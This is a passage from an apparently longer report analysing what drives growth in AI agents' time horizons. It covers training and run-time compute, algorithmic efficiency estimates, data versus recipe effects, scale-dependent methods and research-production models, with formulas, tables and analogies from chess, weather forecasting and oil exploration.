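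Shifting compute toward one use can have a much larger effect when that use starts with a tiny share. Suppose *reinforcement learning*, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards success, rose from 1% to 50% of training compute. Its compute would grow 50-fold even if total training compute stayed constant. After that, its share could at most double.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's January 2026 update, uses this argument to explain the recent steepening. It estimates that time horizons are growing about 10-fold a year, up from about 3-fold before 2024, and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable fraction of compute spending. The timing fits, but the explanation is hard to check because companies rarely disclose how they divide their compute. A slowdown is also not obvious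 so far. METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic pointed towards faster progress, although AI's help with research could be hiding a slowdown from this cause.

### Compute used when a model runs

A model can often do better on a task by working on it for longer, so the compute it uses at run time is an input too. This input became more important in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first *reasoning models*, which write out long chains of working before they answer. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI scores have since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason this way. Epoch AI's trend for training compute has no matching acceleration. Run-time compute and reinforcement learning are two plausible reasons for the difference, but they are hard to separate because reinforcement learning teaches models to use long chains of working well.

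The supply of run-time compute has grown faster than chip sales suggest. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity measured in operations had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity therefore supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. How fast a model produces text depends on how quickly a chip moves data as well as how quickly it calculates, so a new chip may improve much more at serving models than its operations per second indicate (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

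METR doesn't hold run-time spending fixed when it measures time horizons. It lets a model use more and more tokens until the model's success rate stops rising, which METR (2026) describes as roughly equivalent to reporting the score at a high level of spending. If newer models keep improving at spending levels where older models had stopped, the trend in time horizons includes the effect of the extra spending.

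The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that the cost of running the best models is rising faster than their time horizons. He divides the cost of running a model on a task at the edge of its ability by the hours a person would need, which gives an hourly rate to compare with a wage. If horizons and costs both triple, the rate stays the same. If costs rise faster, the best models become worse value compared with people, and the trend in horizons increasingly shows what is possible regardless of cost. From a METR chart of horizons against spending, Ord estimated that OpenAI's o3 cost about \$350 an hour at its full horizon, compared with \$120 for a human engineer, and that hourly rates tended to be higher for models with longer horizons. He concluded that part of the trend depends on growth in spending per task that can't last.

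Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, by Ryan Greenblatt, replies that run-time spending can rise for two quite different reasons. Suppose a task at the model's horizon $h$ would cost a person's hourly wage $w$ times $h$, and the AI does it for a fraction $k$ of that. Its cost is

$$c = k\,w\,h.$$

When $h$ doubles and $k$ stays the same, the cost doubles because the task is twice as big. Such growth can continue for as long as models keep improving. But if $k$ rises to 1, the AI costs as much as the person. Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 came without a large rise in $k$, with exceptions such as the systems that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. His charts illustrate the distinction with invented data, so they don't show whether he is right.

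METR's published test records mostly support Greenblatt. Successful attempts at tasks near each model's horizon typically cost about 3% of what a person would, and this share did not rise as horizons lengthened. Even with the AI's budget capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the horizon has doubled about every three months since 2024. Ord's hourly rates are probably too high, because the budget a model needs to reach its full horizon also has to cover its successes on much longer tasks. He also used provisional prices for o3 and GPT-5, which METR had based on an older, more expensive model. The lower figures may be skewed, though, because models may succeed mainly at tasks that are cheap for their length.

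Another reply, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), points out that every model in Ord's comparison was among the best when it came out, so the comparison misses how quickly a given ability gets cheaper. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to score about 27% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million tokens for the same score. Each token cost more, but the total cost still fell about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of a given ability falls 5- to 10-fold a year, while accepting that benchmarks may overstate the ability of small, cheap models. Falling costs make an expensive ability affordable later, but they don't show how much of the original gain came from spending more.

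A measure that includes cost would help, and METR (2026) has proposed one called the *expenditure horizon*. It is the budget at which people become more cost-effective than AI agents at improving something. METR's first example is a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which each further 1% improvement costs very roughly \$2,500 in human labour.

By a rough calculation, raising spending per task from 3% of the human cost to 100%, a 33-fold increase, could still lengthen the time horizon about 3.2-fold. This assumes that the horizon doubles with every eightfold increase in run-time compute, which Redwood Research gives as an example of weak but still useful returns. The gain would be 1.7 doublings, or about a year of progress at METR's original pace.

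## Algorithmic efficiency and how far compute pays for it

Algorithmic efficiency is much harder to measure than training compute, because ideas can't be counted the way chips can. Most central estimates put its growth at 2.5 to 10 times a year. With training compute growing fivefold a year, efficiency would account for 36% of the growth in effective compute at the low end and 59% at the high end. Some of that share may be due to compute, since developers use compute to find better methods, and some methods work well only in very large training runs.

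### What algorithmic efficiency compares

Let $C_t(q)$ be the least training compute that reaches capability $q$ with the methods and data of date $t$. Algorithmic efficiency relative to a reference date 0 is then

$$A_t(q) = \frac{C_0(q)}{C_t(q)}.$$

Cunningham and colleagues give a simple example in which $q$ is GPT-2's *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text before reinforcement learning. The compute needed to match it fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

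If better methods cut the compute requirement by the same factor at every level of capability, researchers can measure that factor at any $q$, and multiplying $A$ by $C$ gives a well-defined effective compute. Otherwise, a factor measured at GPT-2's level may be badly wrong for a frontier model.

The word "algorithmic" is also too narrow, because most estimates include gains from better training data, which lets a developer reach the same capability with less compute. Many also include *distillation*, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. That 3% doesn't include the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing capability, but it doesn't let a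 developer surpass its best model on the same compute budget.

### Estimates from past models

One approach is to fit a formula to the losses of many past models. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did this with over 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023. In simplified form, their formula is

$$\text{loss} = \frac{k_N}{(N e^{g_N t})^{a}} + \frac{k_D}{(D e^{g_D t})^{b}},$$

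where $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), $D$ is the amount of training text and $t$ is the date. The rates $g_N$ and $g_D$ show how quickly each parameter and each piece of text became more useful. Training compute is roughly proportional to $N \times D$, so algorithmic efficiency grows at the rate $g_N + g_D$. It doubled every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is about 2.7-fold a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3.

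The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still quotes a 2024 study's estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of 2 to 6 a year. This range is probably too narrow. With updated data, Epoch AI estimates a factor of 1.5 to 64 a year.

The formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that developers choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work. If developers with the best methods also use the most data, the fit understates algorithmic progress because it attributes to data some of the gains that came from methods. If good methods let developers use less data, the fit overstates progress.

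Experiments that hold methods fixed put the exponent $b$ at about 0.37, while the fit to past models gave about 0.04. The estimate of the rate of progress divides by $b$, so Whitfill's first guess is that the rate is about nine times too high. If that applied to the whole rate, efficiency would double every six years instead of every 8.4 months. However, the two exponents could differ for other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the sizes of the models in their data. A ninefold error is also hard to reconcile with a direct comparison from Epoch AI. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 from 2020 but scored far higher on a broad knowledge test, which implies efficiency gains of 2 to 5 times a year.

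Another approach uses benchmark scores. For the paper behind the ECI, Ho and colleagues modelled capability as

$$\text{score} = k \ln C + b,$$

where $k$ is the return on compute and $b$ now stands for the quality of a model's methods and data. They estimated $k$ at 0.168 from the three Llama families. Among frontier models, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6, each year. The result depends heavily on $k$. The Llama 2 models alone imply 4 times a year and the Llama 3.1 models 20 times, and the confidence intervals across the families run from 1 to 50.

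They also compared models with similar scores directly, measuring how quickly the compute needed to reach a narrow band of scores fell. The median decline was about 10-fold a year, but estimates for individual bands ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold. With so few models, a single pair can produce an absurd estimate. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute, a pace that would improve efficiency 244 million-fold in a year.

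Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of 3.5-fold annual growth in algorithmic efficiency is the residual of the growth identity. It has the advantage of including some gains from training after the text-prediction phase, but it requires dividing by the elasticity, which explains much of its wide interval. If the horizon doubles every seven months and compute grows fourfold a year, an elasticity of 0.454 leaves 3.4-fold annual growth for algorithms. An elasticity of 0.3 leaves 13-fold growth, and 0.6 leaves only 1.8-fold. The choice of trend matters just as much. With METR's 131-day doubling time for models since 2023 and an elasticity of 0.454, the residual is about 18-fold a year. That would include any gains from reinforcement learning and from using more compute at run time.

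| Method | Source | Efficiency growth per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute to reach GPT-2's loss, 2019–2026 | Cunningham and colleagues | 2.5× | not given |
| Loss fitted to date, model size and data | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× |
| Residual of the growth identity | Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5× | 2–37× |
| Benchmark scores, allowing for compute | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 1–50× |
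| Models matched on benchmark scores | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 10× | 2–400× |

Anson Ho, lead author of both papers by Ho and colleagues, wrote for Epoch AI that his best guess was that algorithmic efficiency across all stages of training rises about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. He thinks the evidence is poor, especially for reinforcement learning and other later stages, where companies publish little about the compute they use.

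### Better data or better models

Statistical fits to past models can't easily separate the effects of better data and better algorithms, because the two arrived together. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated them by experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took an openly published recipe for building and training a model, and a public collection of training text. They then trained models with different combinations of recipe and data across those years, using up to $10^{19}$ FLOP. They compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because losses on a fixed text would not have been comparable between models trained on different data.

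At $10^{19}$ FLOP, switching from 2019 data to 2025 data had the same effect as using 12.0 times the compute, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one had the effect of 3.7 times. The two gains were largely independent, since adding a data effect and a recipe effect explained 88% of the variation in scores. Multiplying the two gains gives a 44-fold improvement over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. Data accounts for about two thirds of the doublings. The 2019 data was about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Newer collections draw on far more of the web and use trained filters to pick the text that improves models most.

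Recent frontier runs use around $10^{26}$ FLOP, ten million times more than the runs in this experiment, and Patel and Han suspect that data matters less at that scale. A large model can absorb poor text that would waste a small model's limited capacity. Strict filtering may also leave so little text that a large model has to train on it dozens of times. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a study in which filtering became less useful as compute grew, until it was best not to filter.

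The experiment probably also underestimates the benefit of better recipes. Much research on model design keeps very large training runs from breaking down or running out of memory, which is of little benefit to a small run. Patel and Han also did not test synthetic data or reinforcement learning.

If data accounts for much of measured algorithmic progress, developers are buying some of that progress. OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on data, including the practice tasks they use for reinforcement learning, according to Epoch AI. Producing synthetic data also takes compute, which the usual figures for training compute leave out.

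### Methods that help only large runs

Some methods are *scale-dependent*, which means that they save a larger factor of compute in larger runs. Suppose that, above some minimum, loss is proportional to $C^{-s_0}$ with the old method and $C^{-s_1}$ with the new one, where $s_1$ is larger. Setting the two losses equal shows that, where the old method needs compute $C$, the new one needs less by a factor

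$$f(C) \propto C^{\,p}, \qquad p = 1 - \frac{s_0}{s_1}.$$

As compute grows, this factor grows too, so measured algorithmic efficiency rises even if nobody invents anything.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements one at a time from a small *transformer*, the design behind almost all current language models, and measured how much extra compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most of the individual improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including the switch to transformers from an older design called the LSTM, reduced it by a factor of only 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so combining the results of studies of single improvements can exaggerate progress.

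By contrast, Ho and colleagues in 2024 had extrapolated a 22,000-fold gain over about a decade, while warning that they saw no gain of that size in their data. To explain the gap, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at one level of loss to 29-fold at a lower loss, which takes more compute to reach. Extrapolating to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023, they estimate that the switch to transformers was equivalent to using 352 times the compute. Training on more text relative to model size, following the "Chinchilla" rule of 2022, was equivalent to another 3.7-fold increase, and all the other improvements together to only about 2.6-fold.

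The total gain from 2012 to 2023 is 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, and 88% of the doublings come from the two scale-dependent changes. The measured rate of progress therefore depends on the model used as the baseline. A *mixture-of-experts* model is a transformer that uses only part of its network for each token. Its efficiency relative to an LSTM would rise by about 63% a year simply because training runs get larger, but it would stay at twice that of an ordinary transformer.

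The extrapolation goes far beyond the experiments. Epoch AI notes that no training run exceeded $10^{18}$ FLOP, and those with LSTMs stayed below $10^{17}$. The two large changes still account for most of the gain if the difference between the exponents is 25% larger or smaller, but better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. Scale may also matter more than the experiments suggest, because Gundlach and colleagues assumed that mixture-of-experts models always save a factor of two, while Forethought cites studies that found savings of 7 and 20 times, which grow with compute.

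These results also don't mean that efficiency stopped improving after the two big changes. Mertens and colleagues' data begin in October 2022, when both changes were already public, and their upper estimate of shared progress still works out to 2.3-fold a year.

Scale dependence changes the attribution in the growth identity. If $A = B\,C^{p}$, where $B$ is the part of efficiency that doesn't depend on the size of the run, then

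$$A \times C = B\,C^{\,1+p},$$

and each doubling of training compute contributes $1 + p$ doublings of effective compute. The 63% annual growth against LSTMs corresponds to a $p$ of about 0.35, since compute grew 4.1-fold a year in that calculation. If the same value applied to the worked example, where compute grew fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, about 44% of the growth in efficiency would come from larger training runs. The true value of $p$ for recent methods is unknown and could well be smaller.

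Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that the distortion is small if companies measure progress often, because it builds up only when compute grows between the discovery of a method and the measurement of its benefit. In his invented example, a company trains its best model on $10^{25}$ FLOP in 2025 and on $3 \times 10^{25}$ in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed $10^{26}$ FLOP to match the new model, so the company reports roughly a threefold gain. To remove the effect of scale, it should apply the 2026 methods to a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain from new methods is 2.5-fold.

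Davidson is guessing how companies calculate their gains, and he asks them to publish the data. His argument works for comparisons between one model and the next, but not for published estimates that span a decade. Even in his example, nearly a quarter of the measured doublings come from the larger run. Frequent comparison also changes how the benefits of scale are counted. Once both models in a comparison are transformers, the transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM counts as a higher return on compute instead of algorithmic progress.

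### Experiments and the steady state

Compute also contributes to algorithmic progress through research. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a literature review and small tests by a University of Chicago team, which found that researchers had needed a lot of compute to develop the largest algorithmic advances and could not validate them with small runs alone. Large experiments also expose bad ideas. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many promising changes stop working at large scale.

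Whitfill and colleagues describe this with an *ideas-production equation*, adapted from the economist Charles Jones's work on growth:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\,E^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}.$$

$E$ is experimental compute and $\delta$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much faster progress becomes when a company runs more experiments at once. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, explains that $\lambda$ is below 1 if parallel projects duplicate each other's work. A positive $\beta$ means that ideas get harder to find as researchers use up easy gains, such as removing duplicate pages from training data. With constant experimental compute, each doubling of efficiency would eventually take $2^{\beta}$ times as long as the one before.

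To see what happens when experimental compute grows, divide both sides by $A$. Writing $g_A$ and $g_E$ for the continuous growth rates of efficiency and experimental compute,

$$g_A = \delta\,E^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}.$$

The growth rate of $g_A$ itself is therefore

$$\frac{1}{g_A}\frac{dg_A}{dt} = \lambda g_E - \beta g_A.$$

If efficiency grows faster than $(\lambda/\beta)\,g_E$, the right-hand side is negative and progress slows down. If efficiency grows more slowly than that, progress speeds up. With steady growth in experimental compute, it settles at

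$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g_E.$$

Near this steady state, the remaining gap halves in a time equal to the doubling time of experimental compute divided by $\lambda$. If experimental compute doubles every six months and $\lambda$ is 1, the gap halves every six months.

Exponential growth in experimental compute can thus produce exponential growth in algorithmic efficiency, even though ideas keep getting harder to find. If experimental and training compute grow at the same rate, effective compute grows $1 + \lambda/\beta$ times as fast as either, and all of its growth comes from growth in compute. To get 3.5-fold annual efficiency growth from fourfold growth in experimental compute, $\lambda/\beta$ would have to be about 0.9. This is not an independent test because, as Davidson notes, researchers commonly estimate this kind of ratio by dividing growth in efficiency by growth in research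 inputs. Any error in measured efficiency therefore also affects the ratio.

Some recent evidence suggests that experiments contribute to efficiency gains. Epoch AI observes that capabilities kept improving over a year in which training compute hardly grew. If efficiency gains came mainly from larger training runs, they should have slowed. Growth in experimental compute could have sustained them, since OpenAI's spending on R&D compute kept rising. But better data or more researchers would also explain the improvement.

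### Adding researchers

In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add researchers as a second input. With $H$ for their number and $\alpha$ for their weight,

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\,\big(E^{1-\alpha} H^{\alpha}\big)^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta},$$

and the same steps lead to the steady state

$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\Big[(1-\alpha)\,g_E + \alpha\,g_H\Big].$$

The calculation for OpenAI uses estimates of 0.67 for $\alpha$ and 0.95 for $\lambda/\beta$, and staff growth of 1.6-fold a year. If experimental compute grows fourfold a year, efficiency grows 2.1-fold, and compute accounts for 59% of that growth and hiring for the rest. If compute stopped growing and hiring continued, efficiency would still grow by about 35% a year.

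Efficiency therefore no longer depends on compute alone, but the effect on capability is modest. Halving compute growth would cut the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%, because training compute still contributes directly. The difference disappears if hiring slows at the same rate as compute, which is plausible when the same investors fund both.

This version assumes that extra researchers can make up for scarce compute. If the two are strong complements, new researchers would soon be waiting for chips to test their ideas, and the version with compute alone would be more accurate. The data don't yet show which is the case.

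The conclusion would change more if AI systems did much of the research, because $H$ would then grow as models improved. Tadepalli holds the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power fixed and asks whether progress would keep accelerating. That requires AI to become able to do new research tasks quickly enough, and to do the tasks it has already taken over with less and less compute. The second requirement is harder to meet. Progress keeps accelerating only if each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles the research that a given amount of compute can do. Tadepalli's central estimate is 1.07 doublings per doubling of effort, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52, and progress keeps accelerating in 49% of the simulations. Uncertainty about the pace of efficiency gains affects that result more than all the other inputs combined. The model leaves out possible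 shortages of compute for experiments and training, which would make acceleration harder.

Cunningham and colleagues' tentative answer for the present is more negative. In their calibration, a one-point rise in the ECI would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for progress to keep accelerating without more outside inputs. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9% since coding agents arrived, though it has been rising.

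## Capability gained per doubling of effective compute

When a developer doubles effective compute, it gets a better model, and researchers can measure the improvement in time horizon using the elasticity. The worked example uses an elasticity of 0.454, which Whitfill and colleagues derived from a fairly small set of models, so their method matters.

### The test on Llama and Qwen models

If the horizon follows a power law, taking logarithms gives

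$$\ln Y = a + \varepsilon \ln A + \varepsilon \ln C.$$

$A$ is the same for all models that a company trained with the same methods, so a plot of their log horizon against log compute should be a straight line with slope $\varepsilon$. Better methods raise the line but don't change its slope. Whitfill and colleagues could therefore check whether the lines are straight and whether families with different methods share a slope.

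They chose Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 because each family comes in several sizes that differ little in methods or data quality. For Llama, they ran METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. They inferred the other horizons from scores on benchmarks, including GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. They left the smallest Qwen model out of the GPQA comparison because even the next size up scored close to chance.

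They fitted a single slope to the resulting 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of family and benchmark. The shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation that remained after accounting for these starting levels (an $R^2$ of 0.906). An $R^2$ of 1 would mean that every combination exactly followed a straight line with the same slope.

The lines flattened among the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues suggest that this is partly because Meta trained all the Llama models on the same text and increased only the number of parameters, from 8 billion to 70 billion to 405 billion. A developer gets more from extra compute by increasing the text as well, which is probably closer to what companies did with the models in METR's trend. To correct for this, the researchers used the Chinchilla formula, which predicts a model's pretraining loss from its parameter count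 and amount of training text. They replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same loss. This improved the fit to an $R^2$ of 0.949 and gave a slope of 0.454.

Some flattening remained. When Whitfill and colleagues let the elasticity change with compute, as $\varepsilon = \beta C^{\rho}$, the best-fitting value of $\rho$ was negative and $R^2$ rose to 0.972. Taken literally, a negative $\rho$ means that the horizon approaches a ceiling that no amount of compute can pass. The slight bend at the end of the line is weak evidence for a ceiling, but it is in the direction that would slow progress.

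Whitfill and colleagues call the evidence broadly consistent with their theory but not decisive, since it covers only two families and shows some of this bending. The 30 observations are also not all independent. Each model appears once per benchmark, so one unusually weak large model would pull down several points together. Both families date from 2024, and neither consists of reasoning models. Anyone applying their slope to today's agents has to assume that it still holds for much longer tasks and for models trained quite differently.

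### What the factor implies for the seven-month trend

At an elasticity of 0.454, one doubling of effective compute makes the horizon 1.37 times as long, and doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times as much effective compute. A seven-month doubling time means $12/7$ doublings a year, so effective compute has to grow each year by a factor of

$$4.6^{12/7} \approx 13.7.$$

Training compute has grown about fivefold a year, which leaves a factor of 2.7 for algorithmic efficiency. The 2024 estimate, which was based on the pretraining losses of past models and did not use time horizons, was also 2.7. The closeness of the match is partly luck, though. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, which is Anson Ho's best guess, effective compute would grow 50-fold and the same elasticity would give a doubling time of 4.7 months.

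The more recent trends are harder to explain. METR's fit since 2023 has the horizon doubling every 131 days, which would require effective compute to grow 70-fold a year if the elasticity hasn't changed. The 89-day doubling time since 2024 would require more than 500-fold growth a year. With training compute growing fivefold a year, efficiency would need to improve 14-fold a year to explain the first trend and more than 100-fold to explain the second. It may have done so, if the efficiency figure includes reinforcement learning and longer reasoning at run time. Alternatively, the elasticity may have risen. If effective compute still grows 13.7-fold a year, an elasticity of 0.74 would account for the trend since 2023, and one of 1.09 for the trend since 2024.

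Combining Ho and colleagues' formulas for compute, capability and horizon gives 0.62, which is between these values and 0.454. At 0.62, doubling compute makes the horizon 1.54 times as long, and doubling the horizon takes about three times the compute. The two estimates aren't fully independent, since much of the evidence for both comes from Llama models.

### The same factor on other scales

Ho and colleagues' capability score rises by 0.168 for each unit of $\ln C$, or about 0.39 for a tenfold increase in compute. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 score 2.51 and 2.65 in their units, and 147 and 150 on Epoch AI's published ECI. One of the paper's units therefore equals roughly 21 published points, though the conversion is imprecise because the two models' scores are so close. At that rate, ten times the compute adds about 8 points. The elasticity of 6.5 that Cunningham and colleagues found for the exponential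 of the ECI is equivalent to 15 points per tenfold increase in effective compute, so the gain seems to be known only to within a factor of two at best.

Pretraining loss has a floor, because some of what comes next in a text is unpredictable. Under the Chinchilla formula, with the exponents its developers published (0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for text), the part of the loss above this floor falls as

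$$C^{-0.154}, \qquad \text{where} \quad 0.154 = \frac{0.34 \times 0.28}{0.34 + 0.28},$$

provided the developer divides the compute between parameters and text in the best way. Ten times the compute removes about 30% of the remaining loss. The next tenfold increase removes 30% of what is left, which is a smaller amount, so progress measured in loss seems to be fading. Yet each of these tenfold increases lengthens the horizon by the same factor, 2.8. Whitfill and colleagues' corrected fit makes the connection fairly direct, because their corrected compute depends only on the predicted loss. Dividing 0.454 by 0.154 shows that the horizon lengthens by about 3% for every 1% cut in the loss above the floor.

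### Chess, weather forecasts and oil wells

Other fields have a much longer history of using more computing power to make progress. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected decades of records from computer chess, computer Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration, and fitted performance in each field to the logarithm of computing power.

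Chess and Go use Elo ratings, in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts the result. Thompson and colleagues found that in chess, ten times the computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points, or 73 points per doubling. A player rated 73 points above an opponent should score about 60%.

| Field and measure | Per tenfold computing power | Per doubling | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
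| Chess, Elo rating | +242 | +73 | 0.88 |
| Go, Elo rating | +246 | +74 | 0.49 |
| Three-day temperature forecast, error | −0.33°F | −0.10°F | 0.94 |
| Protein folding, match to the real structure (0–100) | +6.7 | +2.0 | 0.87 |
| BP's offshore exploration, wells that find oil or gas | +43 percentage points | +13 points | 0.85 |

The quality of the evidence varies. The protein result rests on five data points, because hardly any of the roughly 200 papers the researchers checked gave enough information to calculate the computing power used. The oil result covers only BP, because Thompson and colleagues found too little reliable data on the other three companies they had meant to study. They calculated it after removing the effect of easier sites running out, which lowered the drilling success rate by 14 percentage points a year. BP also cannot keep gaining 43 points with every tenfold increase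 in computing power, because a success rate can't exceed 100%.

In all five fields, computing power had to grow exponentially for performance to improve linearly. The US weather agency's three-day temperature forecasts were off by 5.8°F on average in 1972 and by 3.0°F in 2017. The error fell by a third of a degree for each tenfold increase in computing power, so this improvement took more than eight tenfold increases.

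Thompson and colleagues contrast this pattern with the power laws that economists usually assume, but in chess at least the contrast depends on whether performance is measured in Elo points or in odds. A gap of $d$ Elo points corresponds to odds of $10^{d/400}$, defined as the stronger player's expected score divided by the weaker player's. If ten times the computing power adds 242 points, a program's odds against a fixed opponent rise in proportion to computing power to the power 0.6, so each doubling multiplies them by about 1.5. Thompson and colleagues got an exponent of 0.05 for the same games and computers when they fitted a power law to the Elo ratings themselves. Since the zero of the Elo scale is arbitrary, the odds are the more meaningful choice, and they behave much like the time horizon.

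These factors probably overstate the effect of computing power. Programs and computers improved over the same years, so a fit to computing power alone includes some of the gains from better algorithms. In chess, computing power grew 38% a year, which at 242 Elo points per tenfold increase comes to 34 of the 37.6 points that programs gained each year. That appears to leave almost nothing for better programming, but Thompson and colleagues also cite a study showing that a modern chess program could have played at Garry Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 computer, several years before IBM's Deep Blue beat him using vastly more computing power.

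Thompson and colleagues argue that the effect is still causal, citing tests by engineers in these fields. The US weather agency, for example, can let a forecast run for twice its normal time and see whether it improves. Such tests show that computing power helps, though they don't confirm the exact size of the effect. For chess, Deep Blue's designers separately estimated that hardware ten times as fast would add about 200 Elo points.

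### Why small gains in reliability make tasks much longer

An elasticity of 0.454 can look suspiciously generous beside the slow fall in pretraining loss. Long tasks help to explain it, since one uncorrected mistake can ruin the whole result. Sourbut (2026), in *A (Slightly) Mechanistic Theory for Exponentially Increasing AI Time Horizons?*, treats a task as a chain of subtasks, following an earlier analysis by Toby Ord. If an agent fails each step with probability $p$, it completes a task of $n$ steps with probability

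$$S(n) = (1-p)^n.$$

Setting this to one half gives the longest task that the agent completes half the time:

$$n_{50} = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{0.69}{p}.$$

The horizon is therefore roughly proportional to the reciprocal of the failure rate.

| Success per step | Failure per step | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 7 |
| 98% | 2% | 34 |
| 99% | 1% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 693 |

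Suppose each step of a task takes a person five minutes. If an agent's success rate per step rises from 98% to 99%, its horizon grows from just under three hours to nearly six, although a test of single steps would show a gain of only one percentage point. Raising the rate from 99% to 99.9% adds less than a point but makes the horizon ten times longer.

Whitfill and colleagues' elasticity then implies that each doubling of effective compute cuts the failure rate per step by about 27%, for instance from 2% to 1.5%. Cutting the rate tenfold takes about 160 times as much effective compute, whether the starting rate is 10% or 1%.

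METR found that the 80% horizon is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If every step carried the same risk, it would be only 3.1 times shorter, because $\ln 0.5 / \ln 0.8 = 3.1$. Success therefore falls more gradually with task length than a constant risk per step would predict, probably because tasks of the same length differ in how many hard steps they contain. Nguyen and Fithian found that when an agent tried the same task several times, it either always succeeded or always failed in 83% of cases. They would have expected about 60% if the attempts were independent and the chance of success depended only on the agent and the task's length. Agents seem to fail mostly because there are particular things they cannot do, and much less often through random slips.

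Sourbut's interpretation fits this finding, since he takes $p$ to be the share of subtasks in a field that the agent has not yet learned. He is less sure why this share shrinks exponentially over time. His best guess is that it depends on how much relevant training data the agent has seen, which companies have increased exponentially. If he is right, compute lengthens the horizon largely by letting developers train on more data, and progress in software would carry over only weakly to fields where data is scarce. He admits that the theory doesn't readily explain why agents also do better when they reason for longer.

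### How constant the factor is

On any benchmark with a maximum score, each doubling of compute adds fewer points as scores approach that maximum. In Mertens and colleagues' data, a tenfold increase in compute raised an MMLU-Pro score of 50% to 69%. On a logistic curve, the same increase would raise a score of 90% only to 95%. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, fitted curves that level off in this way to about 7,000 saved versions of models from 2022 to 2026. For each of six benchmarks, they estimated roughly the highest score that models could reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. On four of the benchmarks, the curve held for later models to within 2%. In mathematical reasoning, the highest score attainable with the same pretraining compute kept rising each year.

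The time horizon has no maximum, but its elasticity is unusually high on the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. They also estimated each model's ability without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to METR's published horizons, and closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons were. METR's method fits one straight line across all task lengths, which apparently smooths out the flat stretch. The published trend may therefore have a steadier conversion factor than more accurate horizons would.

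Outside software, the horizon may not be a usable scale. Nguyen and Fithian cite work on video understanding and on a broad range of economically relevant tasks in which the time a person needed poorly predicted whether an AI would succeed, so an elasticity for such tasks would mean very little.

Fixing the reliability at 50% also affects the result. People fail more often on longer tasks too, so an agent can match human reliability at some length while succeeding less than half the time. The forum post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* compares agents with people in this way. It argues that horizons relative to human performance probably grow hyperbolically, and so would reach infinity at a finite date, even if METR's horizons grow exponentially. On that scale, the elasticity would rise without limit as agents approached human reliability. The absurd figure in the title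 shows how unstable the measure becomes near that point, but the objection to a fixed 50% is reasonable.

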